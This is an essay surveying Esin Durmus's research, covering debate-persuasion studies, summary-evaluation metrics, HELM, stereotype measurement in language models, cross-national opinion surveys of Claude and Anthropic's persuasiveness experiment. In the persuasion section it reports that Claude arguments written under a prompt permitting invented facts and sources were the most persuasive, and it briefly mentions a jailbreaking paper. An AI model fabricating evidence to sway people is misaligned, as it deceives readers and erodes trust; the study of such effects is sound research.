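# Esin Durmus: her research from Cornell to Anthropic

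## Her career in outline, and the Cornell research on what wins a debate

Esin Durmus is a computer scientist who studies how language persuades people, and what opinions and values AI systems express. She works at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Her early papers are worth reading mainly because she and her colleagues took the reader into account when most computer scientists had treated persuasion as a problem about text. Her later papers, on whose opinions an AI model reflects and how well it can change someone's mind, bear on questions that AI companies and governments now have to answer.

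According to her website, Durmus was an undergraduate at Koç University in Turkey from September 2010 to May 2015, then did a PhD at Cornell under Claire Cardie from August 2015 to May 2021. From May 2021 to February 2023 she was a postdoctoral researcher in Stanford's natural language processing group, working with Tatsunori Hashimoto and Dan Jurafsky. She joined Anthropic in February 2023 as a research scientist on the Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI affects people.

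In her dissertation, *Towards Understanding Persuasion in Computational Argumentation*, Durmus (2021) recalls that she knew nothing about natural language processing (the computer analysis of text and speech) before Cornell, and that Cardie's introductory course drew her in during her first year. Internships at Amazon and Google then got her interested in computer-generated text, including summaries, and she went to Stanford to pursue that.

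A language model is a program that learns to predict and produce text by repeatedly guessing missing or upcoming words in a large body of text, with each wrong guess slightly changing the numbers inside it. Claude is Anthropic's language model. Computational argumentation is the use of computers to study arguments, both by finding claims and reasons in text (called argument mining) and by predicting the effect of arguments. Durmus worked mostly on predicting their effect. Most of her Cornell studies used statistical models far simpler than a language model, which makes it possible to check which inputs the predictions depended on.

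### Votes on Debate.org

By the late 2010s, computer scientists had found many features of wording associated with persuasive text. Psychologists had known since at least the 1970s that people are less critical of evidence that suits them. A model could therefore wrongly attribute a conservative debater's success to politeness when a conservative reader would have sided with that debater anyway. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) compared the effects of wording with those of prior beliefs. Prior beliefs are the views a reader holds before meeting an argument, such as political or religious views.

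Their data came from Debate.org, a site where two people argued for and against a claim, usually over three or more rounds, and other users voted. Durmus and Cardie collected 67,315 debates, 198,759 votes and the profiles of 36,294 users. Voters marked which side they agreed with before and after the debate, so a switch from PRO to CON shows that the CON debater convinced that voter. They also awarded one point for better conduct, one for spelling and grammar, two for reliable sources and three for more convincing arguments. The winner can therefore be decided by changed minds or by points, and the choice between them matters a lot.

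Durmus and Cardie took users' beliefs from their profiles, where users could state a political and a religious ideology and take a position on 48 "big issues" such as abortion and the death penalty. They encoded each answer as four digits, with a 1 for the option the user had picked ("pro", "con", "no opinion" or "undecided") and a 0 for each of the others, then joined the digits for all the issues into one sequence. To check that the ideology labels were meaningful, they tried to predict users' politics from the issue answers alone. They were right 92.43% of the time, compared with 57.70% for always guessing "conservative". The same test for atheists and Christians was right 82.81% of the time.

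The model used two kinds of input. The belief inputs were whether the voter's ideology matched each debater's and how similar their issue answers were. Similarity was measured as the cosine between the two strings of digits, which, with one answer per issue, equals the share of issues on which the two people gave the same answer. The language inputs were about twenty properties of each debater's text, including length, word choice, politeness, swearing, citations, questions, exclamation marks and the emotional colouring of words. Logistic regression combined the inputs by multiplying each input x by a weight w learned from other ballots, adding the results to a constant b, and converting the total into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)).

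Durmus and Cardie use as an example a debate on the claim "Preschool is a waste of time". In the first round, the PRO debater argues that children learn very little at preschool and would do better to spend the year with a full-time parent. The CON debater replies that the right school can be a great help to a parent, and that children need somewhere to meet other children. The paper doesn't give the debaters' politics or a prediction for this debate, so suppose that PRO is a conservative, CON is a liberal, and a liberal reader votes. She shares CON's answer on 36 of the 48 issues and PRO's on 20, so her similarity scores are 0.75 and 0.42. Her ideology also matches CON's and not PRO's, and a model that has learned to weight those inputs heavily will predict that she favours CON. If she gives CON all four categories on her ballot, CON wins 7–0 and the prediction counts as correct.

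If a conservative reads the same debate, a model with only language inputs has to repeat its first answer because the words haven't changed, while the belief model switches to PRO. Whenever two voters disagree about a debate, the language model must get one of them wrong. This limits its accuracy, and Durmus and Cardie calculated the limit for each test.

They ran two tests, each on one topic and again on all topics. For politics, they took debates between a conservative and a liberal, and predicted which debater each conservative or liberal voter would give more points. For religion, they took debaters of different religious ideologies and voters who shared one of them, kept only voters whose stance had changed, and predicted which debater had changed it. The best accuracies, in per cent, were these:

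| Prediction | Always guess the commoner side | Beliefs only | Language only | Both | Ceiling for language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More points, Politics debates | 50.91 | 80.40 | 59.60 | 81.81 | 75.35 |
| More points, all topics | 51.75 | 73.96 | 56.88 | 75.20 | 74.53 |
| Changed the voter's mind, Religion debates | 56.10 | 65.37 | 65.37 | 66.42 | 92.86 |
| Changed the voter's mind, all topics | 57.31 | 62.97 | 61.01 | 65.74 | 95.77 |

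In debates on politics, knowing only whether a voter and a debater share an ideology is enough to predict four votes in five correctly. Even a perfect model using only the language of the debate could have predicted at most 75.35%.

But a liberal voter can award a liberal debater more points without changing her mind, and the politics test includes voters whether or not they changed theirs. When Durmus and Cardie counted only voters who changed their stance, beliefs and language tied exactly on religious debates, and beliefs led by about two points across all topics. Their main finding, that prior beliefs matter more than language, is therefore well supported for how people score debaters but only weakly supported for what changes their minds.

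For religious debates, when the model used only language, personal pronouns were one of its two best inputs. They added nothing once the model also included the voter's religion. So a researcher who ignores the audience may well give the wrong advice about how to write.

### The larger corpus, and a result that points the other way

A year later, Durmus and Cardie (2019) released a fuller version of the data in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation on Online Debating*. The dataset contains 78,376 debates from October 2007 to November 2017, with 606,102 comments, 199,210 votes and 45,348 user profiles. The most important addition was users' histories, which let researchers follow one person's debates, votes, comments and friendships over years.

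To show how the data could be used, Durmus and Cardie predicted which side won a debate on total points. They kept only long, completed debates with at least five voters and no tie, which left 1,635, about 2% of the collection. Inputs about the people involved gave 68.43% accuracy, language inputs gave 60.28%, and the two together gave 71.35%. Always guessing the more common winning side gave 57.23%. The best single input was the debater's earlier win rate, at 65.78%. It was counted as information about the person, but someone who has won most of their past debates may have won them by arguing well. Some of the accuracy attributed to the people inputs therefore probably reflects skill with words that the language inputs were too crude to detect. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) adds inputs for which statements in a debate support which others,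 information that can't be captured by counting features such as exclamation marks.

The dissertation has a longer study of the same kind, which Durmus and Cardie first published in 2019. Durmus paired users who had taken part in equally many debates. In each pair, one user later won at least 70% of their debates and the other at most 30%, and a model had to pick out the more successful one. Among 957 pairs in which both users had started badly, the most useful inputs described who voted in a user's debates and whose debates the user voted in. The model scored 69.65 out of 100 with these inputs, 64.24 with language, and 78.05 with all the useful inputs combined. Durmus points out that users who went on to win more may just have learned to choose topics they knew and opponents they could beat, so taking part may not have made them better debaters.

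*Persuasion of the Undecided* (Longpré, Durmus and Cardie, 2019) fits poorly with the main 2018 finding. It covered only ballots from voters who had changed their position, 4,360 from voters who began undecided and 2,642 from voters who switched sides. This time, inputs about language gave more accurate predictions than inputs about the audience: 66.95% against 61.47% for the undecided, and 66.65% against 61.54% for the switchers. Using both gave 69.01% and 67.22%, respectively.

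Longpré and colleagues call this surprising and suspect that the choice of topics explains it. Their ballots came from every category, whereas the 2018 study concentrated on politics and religion, where the big issues are most relevant. Topics can explain only part of the difference, because Durmus and Cardie also ran both of their tests on all topics, and beliefs came out ahead there too. The selection of debates probably matters more. In 2018 the two debaters always came from opposite camps and the voter always belonged to one of them, so the voter's ideology always matched one debater's. Longpré and colleagues imposed no such condition, and in a debate between two liberals, a voter's liberalism doesn't help predict the vote. The most lopsided 2018 figures also concern points rather than changed minds, which makes the two papers easier to reconcile.

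In the same paper, Longpré and colleagues suggest that undecided voters respond more to the content of an argument, and switchers more to how the debater comes across, which would agree with research on election campaigns. They infer this from which language inputs they could drop without losing accuracy. For the undecided, dropping citations, swearing and references to the opponent raised accuracy from 69.01% to 69.17%, a difference of about seven ballots out of 4,360. The idea may be right, but that difference is too small to support it.

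### Where a claim stands in an argument

Besides the reader's beliefs and the text's wording, Durmus studied the role of what the reader has just read. *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact* (Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie, 2019) uses data from another site, Kialo, where users jointly build an argument as a tree. A thesis sits at the top, and every claim below it supports or opposes the claim directly above. Users rate each claim's impact on five levels, from none to very high, with the whole argument in view. Faisal Ladhak also worked with Durmus on summaries.

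They gathered 47,219 rated claims on 741 topics, with 241,884 votes. One tree starts from the thesis that torture is an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners. The objection that it is wrong to harm a defenceless person drew mostly "very high" votes. A supporting claim beneath it, about state actors who harm people without due process, drew mostly "no impact" and "low impact" votes. The same claim can also receive different ratings in different places, and a model given only the claim could not predict that difference.

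For the test, they merged the five levels into three and kept the 7,386 claims that had at least five votes and more than 60% agreement. They took BERT, an early language model from Google, and trained it further on this task. They measured it by F1, a score out of 100 that combines how often the model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, averaged here over the three levels. Durmus reports a score of 51.53 when the model received only the claim and 55.98 when it also received the three claims leading up to it. Adding only the claim directly above gave 54.00, too small a gain to rule out chance.

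Context improves the predictions by about four and a half points, but the task remains hard. Liu, Ou and colleagues, in *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification*, also found that context helps with this task, and that it helps more when the model is also given the relation between each claim and the next. In one of Durmus's simpler comparisons, a model given only users' ratings of the preceding claim, and no text, scored 46.61. Perhaps strong claims attract strong replies. It could just as well be that people who like a line of argument vote up every claim in it.

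### What the dissertation claims, and how far the evidence carries it

Durmus concludes from these studies that persuasion depends on the argument, its source and its audience, and that a researcher who wants to understand any one of them has to model all three together. Psychologists had said much the same for decades. Her contribution was to measure it using tens of thousands of real debates. The best-supported result of the project is that the combined model beat models with only one kind of information in nearly every comparison. The evidence for any fixed ranking of the factors is much weaker, since the order changed with the outcome and the choice of debates.

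She also saw a use for this research in systems that tailor arguments to their readers, so that people consider views they would not otherwise encounter. *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024) describes related work from 2021, in which Alshomary and colleagues generated claims on subjects like abortion to suit an audience's beliefs. The same technique could also serve propagandists, and Durmus writes that such systems should be open about what they are and require the user's consent.

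The numbers in these results probably don't apply far beyond Debate.org. The users were mostly American, they chose to spend their free time arguing with strangers, and nobody checked their profiles. The beliefs study used an even narrower sample, because Durmus and Cardie left out anyone who declined to give a position on even one big issue. Only 740 users, about 2% of the profiles, met that condition and also called themselves conservative or liberal. One would expect people who declare an ideology and take positions on dozens of controversies to vote by ideology more than the average reader does, so 80% is likely too high for that reader.

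Establishing cause is harder, because voters on the site could see the debaters' profiles. A Christian who sided with a Christian may have found the argument more convincing or may have voted out of loyalty to a fellow Christian, and the ballot cannot separate the two. The change of stance is also uncertain, since voters gave both their "before" and "after" answers on the same post-debate ballot, and the first may be a recollection. Durmus calls the findings correlational and makes no causal claim.

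Researchers can't randomly assign people a religion, but they can choose which argument people read. Lukin and colleagues (2017) had already taken an approach closer to this in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They recorded participants' personalities and prior beliefs, showed them factual or emotional exchanges from a political forum, and measured how much their beliefs changed. Durmus ran her own experiment at Anthropic in 2024, testing arguments that included some written by language models.

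## Stanford: how to test language models, and the stereotypes they repeat

At Stanford, Durmus worked with Tatsunori Hashimoto mainly on how to test computer-generated text, and with Dan Jurafsky on the stereotypes in it. Her debate research had shown how easily a model can make wording seem to explain a result when the audience's politics is the real explanation. At Stanford, she and her colleagues found a similar mistake in the scores researchers use to judge generated text.

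### Checking a summary by asking questions

A generated summary is faithful if its source text supports every claim in it. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives the example of an article about the death of the world's oldest person, a woman born on March 5, 1898. A summarisation program wrote that she had died on that date. The sentence reads well and reuses the article's words, but it is false.

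This work predates Stanford, and Durmus did most of it at Amazon. She and her co-authors first asked people to judge whether sentences from several summarisation programs were faithful to the original news articles, leaving out any sentence copied straight from the article. The articles came from two standard collections. In the CNN and Daily Mail collection, the sample summaries stay close to the article's wording, so programs trained on them mostly learn to copy and trim. In XSum, a single sentence sums up each BBC article, mostly in new words. Programs tended to make up more when they reworded more. On average, 95% of judges called the best program's sentences faithful on the CNN and Daily Mail collection, but only 61% did on XSum.

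FEQA automates the check. One real error from the paper is a sentence saying that the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a Premier League match. The program hides a name or noun phrase, here "Dean Marney", and a language model writes a question that the hidden words answer. In this case, the question is who, along with Steven Reid, could return. A second model answers it using only the article, and gives Ross Wallace. The two answers share no words, so this question scores 0. If another question hid Steven Reid's name and the second model found the same name in the article, that question would score 1, and the sentence would average 0.5.

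On the CNN and Daily Mail sentences, FEQA's scores had a correlation of 0.32 with the human judgements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best of the older scores, which mostly counted shared words, reached 0.13. On XSum, FEQA reached 0.26 and no other score had a statistically significant correlation. FEQA was clearly better than the older scores but still not very good, since a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the judgements. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the answering model had behaved correctly on 78. They concluded that the final check should still involve people.

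FEQA also can't detect omissions, because all its questions come from the summary. A summary that leaves out an article's main point can get a perfect score.

Faisal Ladhak, then at Columbia University, co-authored most of the summarisation work that followed. He, Durmus and two others built *WikiLingua* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2020), a dataset for summarising across languages. They took how-to guides in 18 languages from the website WikiHow and matched them across languages by the pictures that illustrate each step.

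### Scores that reward copying

FEQA is a reference-free score, which means it needs no human-written summary for comparison. By 2022, several such scores matched human judgments fairly well. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) suspected that this match was misleading for some of them. A program that copies long passages from an article rarely gets the facts wrong, so a score that only detects copying will look like a good measure of faithfulness if you compare programs that copy heavily with programs that reword everything.

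Durmus and her colleagues tested two scores, FactCC and DAE, both trained to judge whether an article supports a summary. For comparison, they used density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. Density does not measure meaning. The human ratings covered summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by 16 systems.

FactCC and DAE scores both correlated much more strongly with density, a measure of copying, than with the human ratings of the summaries. FactCC had a correlation of 0.59 with density and 0.36 with the ratings. For DAE the figures were 0.76 and 0.38. Density on its own matched the human ratings about as well as DAE and better than FactCC.

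Developers mostly want to know which of two systems is better, so Durmus and her colleagues also counted how often each score ranked a pair of systems in the same order as the human judges did. They did this for all 16 systems, then for only those that were highly faithful and copied little, a group that included the best systems of the time.

| Score | Correlation with density | Right order, all pairs (%) | Right order, faithful systems that reword (%) |
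|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | n/a | 81.01 | 40.45 |
| FactCC | 0.59 | 78.87 | 38.26 |
| DAE | 0.76 | 80.39 | 37.88 |
| Their new score | 0.28 | 85.27 | 59.20 |

Density also gets around 80%, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. Among the systems that people wanted to compare, both trained scores did worse than chance.

The last row shows Durmus and colleagues' attempt to fix this. Their model converts the article and summary into a list of numbers, then predicts faithfulness from the list. They added a second part, trained to predict density from the same list, and reversed its effect on the rest of the model so that training removed information about copying. A nearly identical model without this addition got only 27.70% of the harder pairs right, so the addition clearly helped. But 59% is not far above chance, and the method works only if somebody has already identified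 the shortcut to remove. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the harder group was only part of a set of 16 systems, all summarising the same news collection.

The problem also appeared in chatbot conversations. On one set of them, a measure combining a reply's length with the predictability of its wording matched human ratings better than any of three trained scores. FEQA was not among the scores tested, so these results don't show how much it depends on copying.

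Durmus and Ladhak also contributed to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), a larger study in which people rated summaries by ten language models. The researchers found that training a model to follow instructions mattered more than its size. They also found that the reference summaries in the standard collections were worse than most systems' output, and that people liked the best model's summaries as much as those of freelance writers.

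Deutsch, Dror and Roth later went further in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022). They argued that a reference-free score amounts to using one text generator to grade another, and so favours systems that resemble the grader. They recommended using such scores to diagnose faults, not to measure progress.

Researchers still ask people to check summaries. In *SCURank* (2026), a summarisation paper, three annotators compared each pair of summaries and rated them for faithfulness, among other things. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten doctors spent more than 120 hours on 200 summaries. That is more than 36 minutes per summary, which helps explain why automatic scoring remains tempting.

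### HELM: thirty models on the same tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models. By 2022 there were many, but developers chose different ones, so two well-known models might have no published test in common. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this with HELM, a benchmark introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They ran 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions about a news article or summarising it. The average model had results for 17.9% of these scenarios before HELM and 96% afterwards.

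They used seven kinds of metric:

- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right
- robustness, or whether accuracy survives typos and similar changes to the input
- fairness, which includes whether accuracy survives a change of dialect
- bias in the generated text
- toxicity in the generated text
- efficiency, or the time and computing power a model needs

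Most earlier benchmarks focused on accuracy and measured qualities such as toxicity on separate datasets, which hides trade-offs. Someone choosing a model to answer customers' questions needs to know how well it handles misspellings in those questions, and a robustness score from an unrelated task may not help. Liang and colleagues therefore measured as many of the seven metrics as they could on every core scenario, covering 98 of the 112 combinations of metric and scenario.

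On questions about the plots of books and films, a large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 72.6%, the third-best accuracy of all the models tested. With typos and similar changes, its score fell to 38.9%. Based on accuracy alone, it would have seemed one of the safest choices.

But giving every model the same test doesn't make the test fair to all of them. On one multiple-choice task, the ranking of models depends heavily on how the possible answers are presented. Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% when it saw each answer separately and 30.2% when it saw them all together, as in an exam.

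HELM has about 50 authors, and Durmus's part in it was small. According to the contribution statement, she helped design and analyse the summarisation scenarios, including the human evaluation, and Ladhak led that work. The automatic summarisation scores largely failed to reflect differences in quality between the models, which agrees with her earlier findings.

She had a bigger role in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), a study of people using language models for tasks like conversation and writing metaphors. She led the summarisation team through study design, data collection and analysis.

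HELM kept growing for several years, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models announced an Arabic version in December 2025. The project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers keep the code and leaderboards available, but the leaderboards will get no new evaluations, and some tests may break as companies withdraw old models. HELM's 2022 rankings are now out of date, but the case for measuring several qualities on the same task doesn't depend on them.

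### Marked Personas: stereotypes that sound like compliments

Liang and colleagues acknowledged that HELM's measures of social bias were largely unverified. Many existing tests of stereotyping relied on sentences or word lists prepared in advance, so they could miss stereotypes that researchers had not thought to include. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) instead let the model write freely and looked for patterns in the text.

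They began by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, for descriptions of imaginary people, which they called personas. A typical prompt told the model to imagine being an Asian woman and to describe itself. They used six prompts for each of 15 groups (five races or ethnicities combined with three genders) and collected 15 answers to each prompt from each model, for a total of 2,700 personas.

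Linguists call a category marked when people tend to mention it, and unmarked when people take it for granted. American writers, for instance, often mention a person's race only if the person isn't white. Cheng and colleagues next used this distinction to compare the wording of the personas. They treated "white" and "man" as the unmarked defaults and searched for words that were unusually common in the personas of other groups.

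For each word they calculated its odds in two sets of personas, meaning the number of times it appears divided by the number of all other words. They took the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds and divided it by its standard error:

z = ln(odds₁ / odds₂) / SE

A word counted as distinctive if z was above 1.96, a common threshold for statistical significance. In an invented example, "petite" appears 40 times in 10,000 words about Asian women and twice in 10,000 words about white people. The logarithm of the ratio is about 3.0 and its standard error about 0.72, so z is about 4.1 and the word passes the threshold. The actual calculation also uses word counts from the rest of the dataset, which keeps rare words from passing by chance. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word had to pass twice, once against the white personas and once against the men.

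The distinctive words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "silky". Those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and those for Black women included "strength" and "resilience". In one GPT-4 persona, an Asian woman has almond-shaped eyes that convey "quiet strength and wisdom" and a petite frame that lets her move through life without drawing attention. In another, a white man mentions that his pale skin reddens if he isn't careful with sunscreen.

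A filter for insults would catch hardly any of this. The GPT-4 personas averaged 0.83 and the GPT-3.5 personas 0.93 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, and none of the top distinctive words was negative. Cheng and colleagues argue that flattering stereotypes still do harm. They cite research linking the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health, and point out that praising resilience can make hardship seem normal.

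Cheng and colleagues also compared the models with people. In an earlier study by other researchers, Black and white Americans had responded to the same prompts by describing themselves or imagining themselves as the other race. The models' personas contained a larger share of words from published lists of Black and white stereotypes than the people's descriptions did. But GPT-3.5 used more words from the "Black" list for its white personas than for its Black ones. That list includes "tall" and "athletic," which GPT-3.5 also used for white people. This is a fair reason to distrust fixed lists, as Cheng and colleagues do, but it also weakens their evidence that the models stereotype more than people do.

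The prompts may explain some of the differences between groups. A model told to describe an Asian woman has to write something that fits, and some distinctive words are plain physical description, such as "blue" and "blonde" for white personas and "dark" for others. The prompts are a weaker explanation for words about character or life history, because nothing in them requires a Black woman to be resilient, or people of most non-white groups to talk about their culture and heritage when white people don't. Similar patterns appeared in stories the models wrote. The stories about Asians featured martial arts, while the only distinctive words for the default groups, apart from explicit labels, were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop".

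The study is also limited to English text, American stereotypes and OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers decided in advance which groups to treat as the default. It can't establish where the flattery came from. OpenAI may have trained the models to avoid insults but not compliments, or the models may have learned the pattern from their training text. As outsiders, the researchers could examine only the models' output, but at Anthropic in 2024, Durmus could run a bias experiment on Claude's internal features.

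Cheng and colleagues won the Social Impact Award at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional society in the field.

In a companion study of image generators, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) asked Stable Diffusion for 100 faces for each of ten occupations. Durmus was one of five equal first contributors. About 99% of the software developers it generated were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. The 99% is approximate because another model classified the faces by race, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by classification errors. Neither rewording the request nor the safeguards OpenAI had added to its own generator, DALL·E, reliably prevented stereotypes. Stanford CRFM has since used the HELM framework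 to evaluate image generators too.

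## First Anthropic studies: whose opinions a model reflects, and how well it persuades

The first study Durmus led at Anthropic built on a Stanford paper, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), in which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' responses to opinion polls with those of Americans. They found that the models' answers leaned towards those of liberal, college-educated people. The Anthropic study extended the comparison to other countries. Durmus then returned to persuasion and stereotypes. She also co-wrote *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), a security paper about long prompts.

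### Opinion polls for a language model

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions that people in many countries had already answered. They took 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international academic project. The questions include whether men make better business executives than women and whether employers should favour their own country's citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. According to the contribution statement, Durmus mainly designed the study, led it and ran most of the experiments.

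They tested one Anthropic model. Most of its training text was in English, and most of the people who gave feedback on its answers were North Americans. Anthropic had also trained it with Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers to fit a written list of principles.

A person picks one answer to a survey question, but a language model assigns a probability to every option. Durmus and colleagues compared those probabilities (P) with the shares of a country's respondents who had picked each option (Q). For each question, they calculated 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far P and Q each lie from their average, M:

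similarity = 1 − √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

Each sum runs over the answer options. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 1 if the model and the country match exactly and 0 if they have no answer in common. A country's overall score is the average over its questions.

In an invented example, a question has two options, and the model assigns a 90% probability to "agree" and 10% to "disagree". 60% of people in country A agree, as do 30% in country B. The similarity is 0.70 for A and 0.46 for B. If a second question gives 0.80 for A and 0.84 for B, the averages are 0.75 and 0.65, so the model's answers are closer to country A's overall.

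The model's answers were often far more lopsided than any country's. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy. In the surveys, 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

Durmus and colleagues first asked the questions as written. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers thought the likely causes were English training text and feedback from Americans, but they didn't test this. They found that the amount of feedback training made no strong difference, which is some evidence against feedback as a cause.

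Next, they asked the model how someone from each of six countries would answer. Its answers became most similar to those of people in the country named, but some were caricatures. When they asked whether sex between unmarried adults is moral, without naming a country, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how a Russian would answer, the probability was 73.9%, and its explanation was that Russians hold traditional family values and follow Orthodox morality. Only about 31% of Russians surveyed had chosen that answer, about the same as in the United States, and 42.1% had called such sex acceptable.

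Finally, they had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Its answers in Russian still resembled American, Canadian and European opinion more than Russian opinion. When asked in English how a Turk would view public calls for violent protest, the model answered that the government should be able to prevent them, as did 57% of Turks surveyed. When the question was in Turkish, its answer favored free speech. Bad translation probably isn't the reason, because native speakers rated samples of the translations in all three languages above 4.6 out of 5.

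### How far to trust a multiple-choice answer

The most damaging criticism of this method comes from *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). It put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA itself to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. The country whose opinions a model seems to reflect may therefore depend on the format of the question.

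Khan and colleagues also re-examined a report that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. In the original study, the model had to choose one side or the other. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison.

Durmus and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They shuffled the answer options and found that their main conclusions stayed largely the same. Both results can be right, because random shifts on single questions partly cancel out across 2,556 questions. Shifts in a consistent direction don't cancel out, though, and shuffling can't show how being forced to choose an option affects the answers. The finding of a broad Western lean is therefore much more reliable than the model's percentage on any one question.

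*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) found that models matched national cultures better when they could answer freely instead of having to pick an option. But *GYROval* (2026) describes the direction of this effect as disputed, and cites another group that found models' survey answers were close to random after correcting for the order and labels of the options.

### Claude and the World Values Survey since then

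In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) took 55 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagree strongly and asked Claude Sonnet 4 each one five times. Claude's answers still leaned Western, but not specifically toward the United States. They correlated best with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), while the United States came 14th (0.77) and Libya came last (0.28).

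On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. Pourdavood calls this "beyond all human populations", which makes it sound stranger than it is. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude answered 10 out of 10 every time. A country can average 10 only if everyone in it answers 10. The highest national average was 9.02, so many people in that country almost certainly answered 10 too.

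Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice, including one from a parent whose son had just come out as gay, and added a line that placed the user in one of 12 countries. The tone of the advice varied a little, but its substance barely changed for any country. Claude itself scored the replies, although a human rater agreed closely with it on a sample of 40.

Telling a model where the user lives is a weaker cue than asking it to predict what people there think. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches and translation on 101 World Values Survey questions in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. Translation moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of people who speak the language. Asking how someone from a country would answer moved all four models' answers closer to that country's. It closed about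 21% of the gap between GPT-5.4's plain English answers and the country's, and about 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This fits the 2023 results on translation and naming a country, though the gains from naming one are modest.

The way Durmus and colleagues scored the questions that named a country also has a problem. A model that gives an answer 74% may be 74% sure that it is the most common answer, without believing that 74% of people would give it. On unmarried sex, the 2023 model was wrong under either reading, since more Russians had said "acceptable". Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, avoided this problem by asking models directly what percentage of a population would pick each option. On a map of values where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre, Claude Opus 4.8 placed countries an average of 0.18 units from their latest surveyed position.

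That is a good result, but Claude's picture was out of date, best matching surveys taken an average of seven years before the latest one. For ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, Claude captured a median of 45% of the change. A model can evidently describe fairly well what people in a country think while its own answers and advice stay close to northern European views.

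### Measuring how well Claude persuades

On Debate.org, voters' existing beliefs had made it hard to tell whether an argument had persuaded anyone. So for Anthropic's *Measuring Model Persuasiveness* (April 2024), Durmus and five colleagues chose topics on which fewer people would have firm views, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. The study had 3,832 participants and covered 28 topics, with one claim on each side.

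For each of the 56 claims, three participants wrote an argument of about 250 words, and the most persuasive writer earned a bonus. Five Claude models wrote arguments for the same claims, using four prompts. One asked for a compelling case, one for an expert's rhetoric and one for logical reasoning. The fourth let the model make up facts and sources.

Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument in favour of it, and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and the argument's score was the average change in their ratings.

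The human arguments scored highest overall. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Instant 1.2 scored lowest. Among both the small and the large models, each generation was more persuasive than the one before. Most readers' ratings either stayed the same or rose by one point. The prompt that allowed the models to make things up produced the most persuasive arguments, which suggests that readers often didn't check what they were told.

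Anthropic acknowledges the study's limits. Readers saw a single argument and couldn't respond to it, the human writers weren't professionals, and the topics suited an American audience. Nobody tested whether the new opinions lasted or affected what people did. Some participants may also have reported a change because they thought the researchers wanted one. The control group read arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their ratings. That doesn't rule out politeness as an explanation, because someone who would politely change a rating by a point on space policy won't necessarily do so on a plain fact.

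A bigger weakness in the claim that persuasiveness rises "as models get larger and more capable" is that the five models differed in training as well as size, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) describes a much larger test, with 25,982 American adults and ten policy issues. It concludes that making models bigger will soon add very little to the persuasiveness of single messages.

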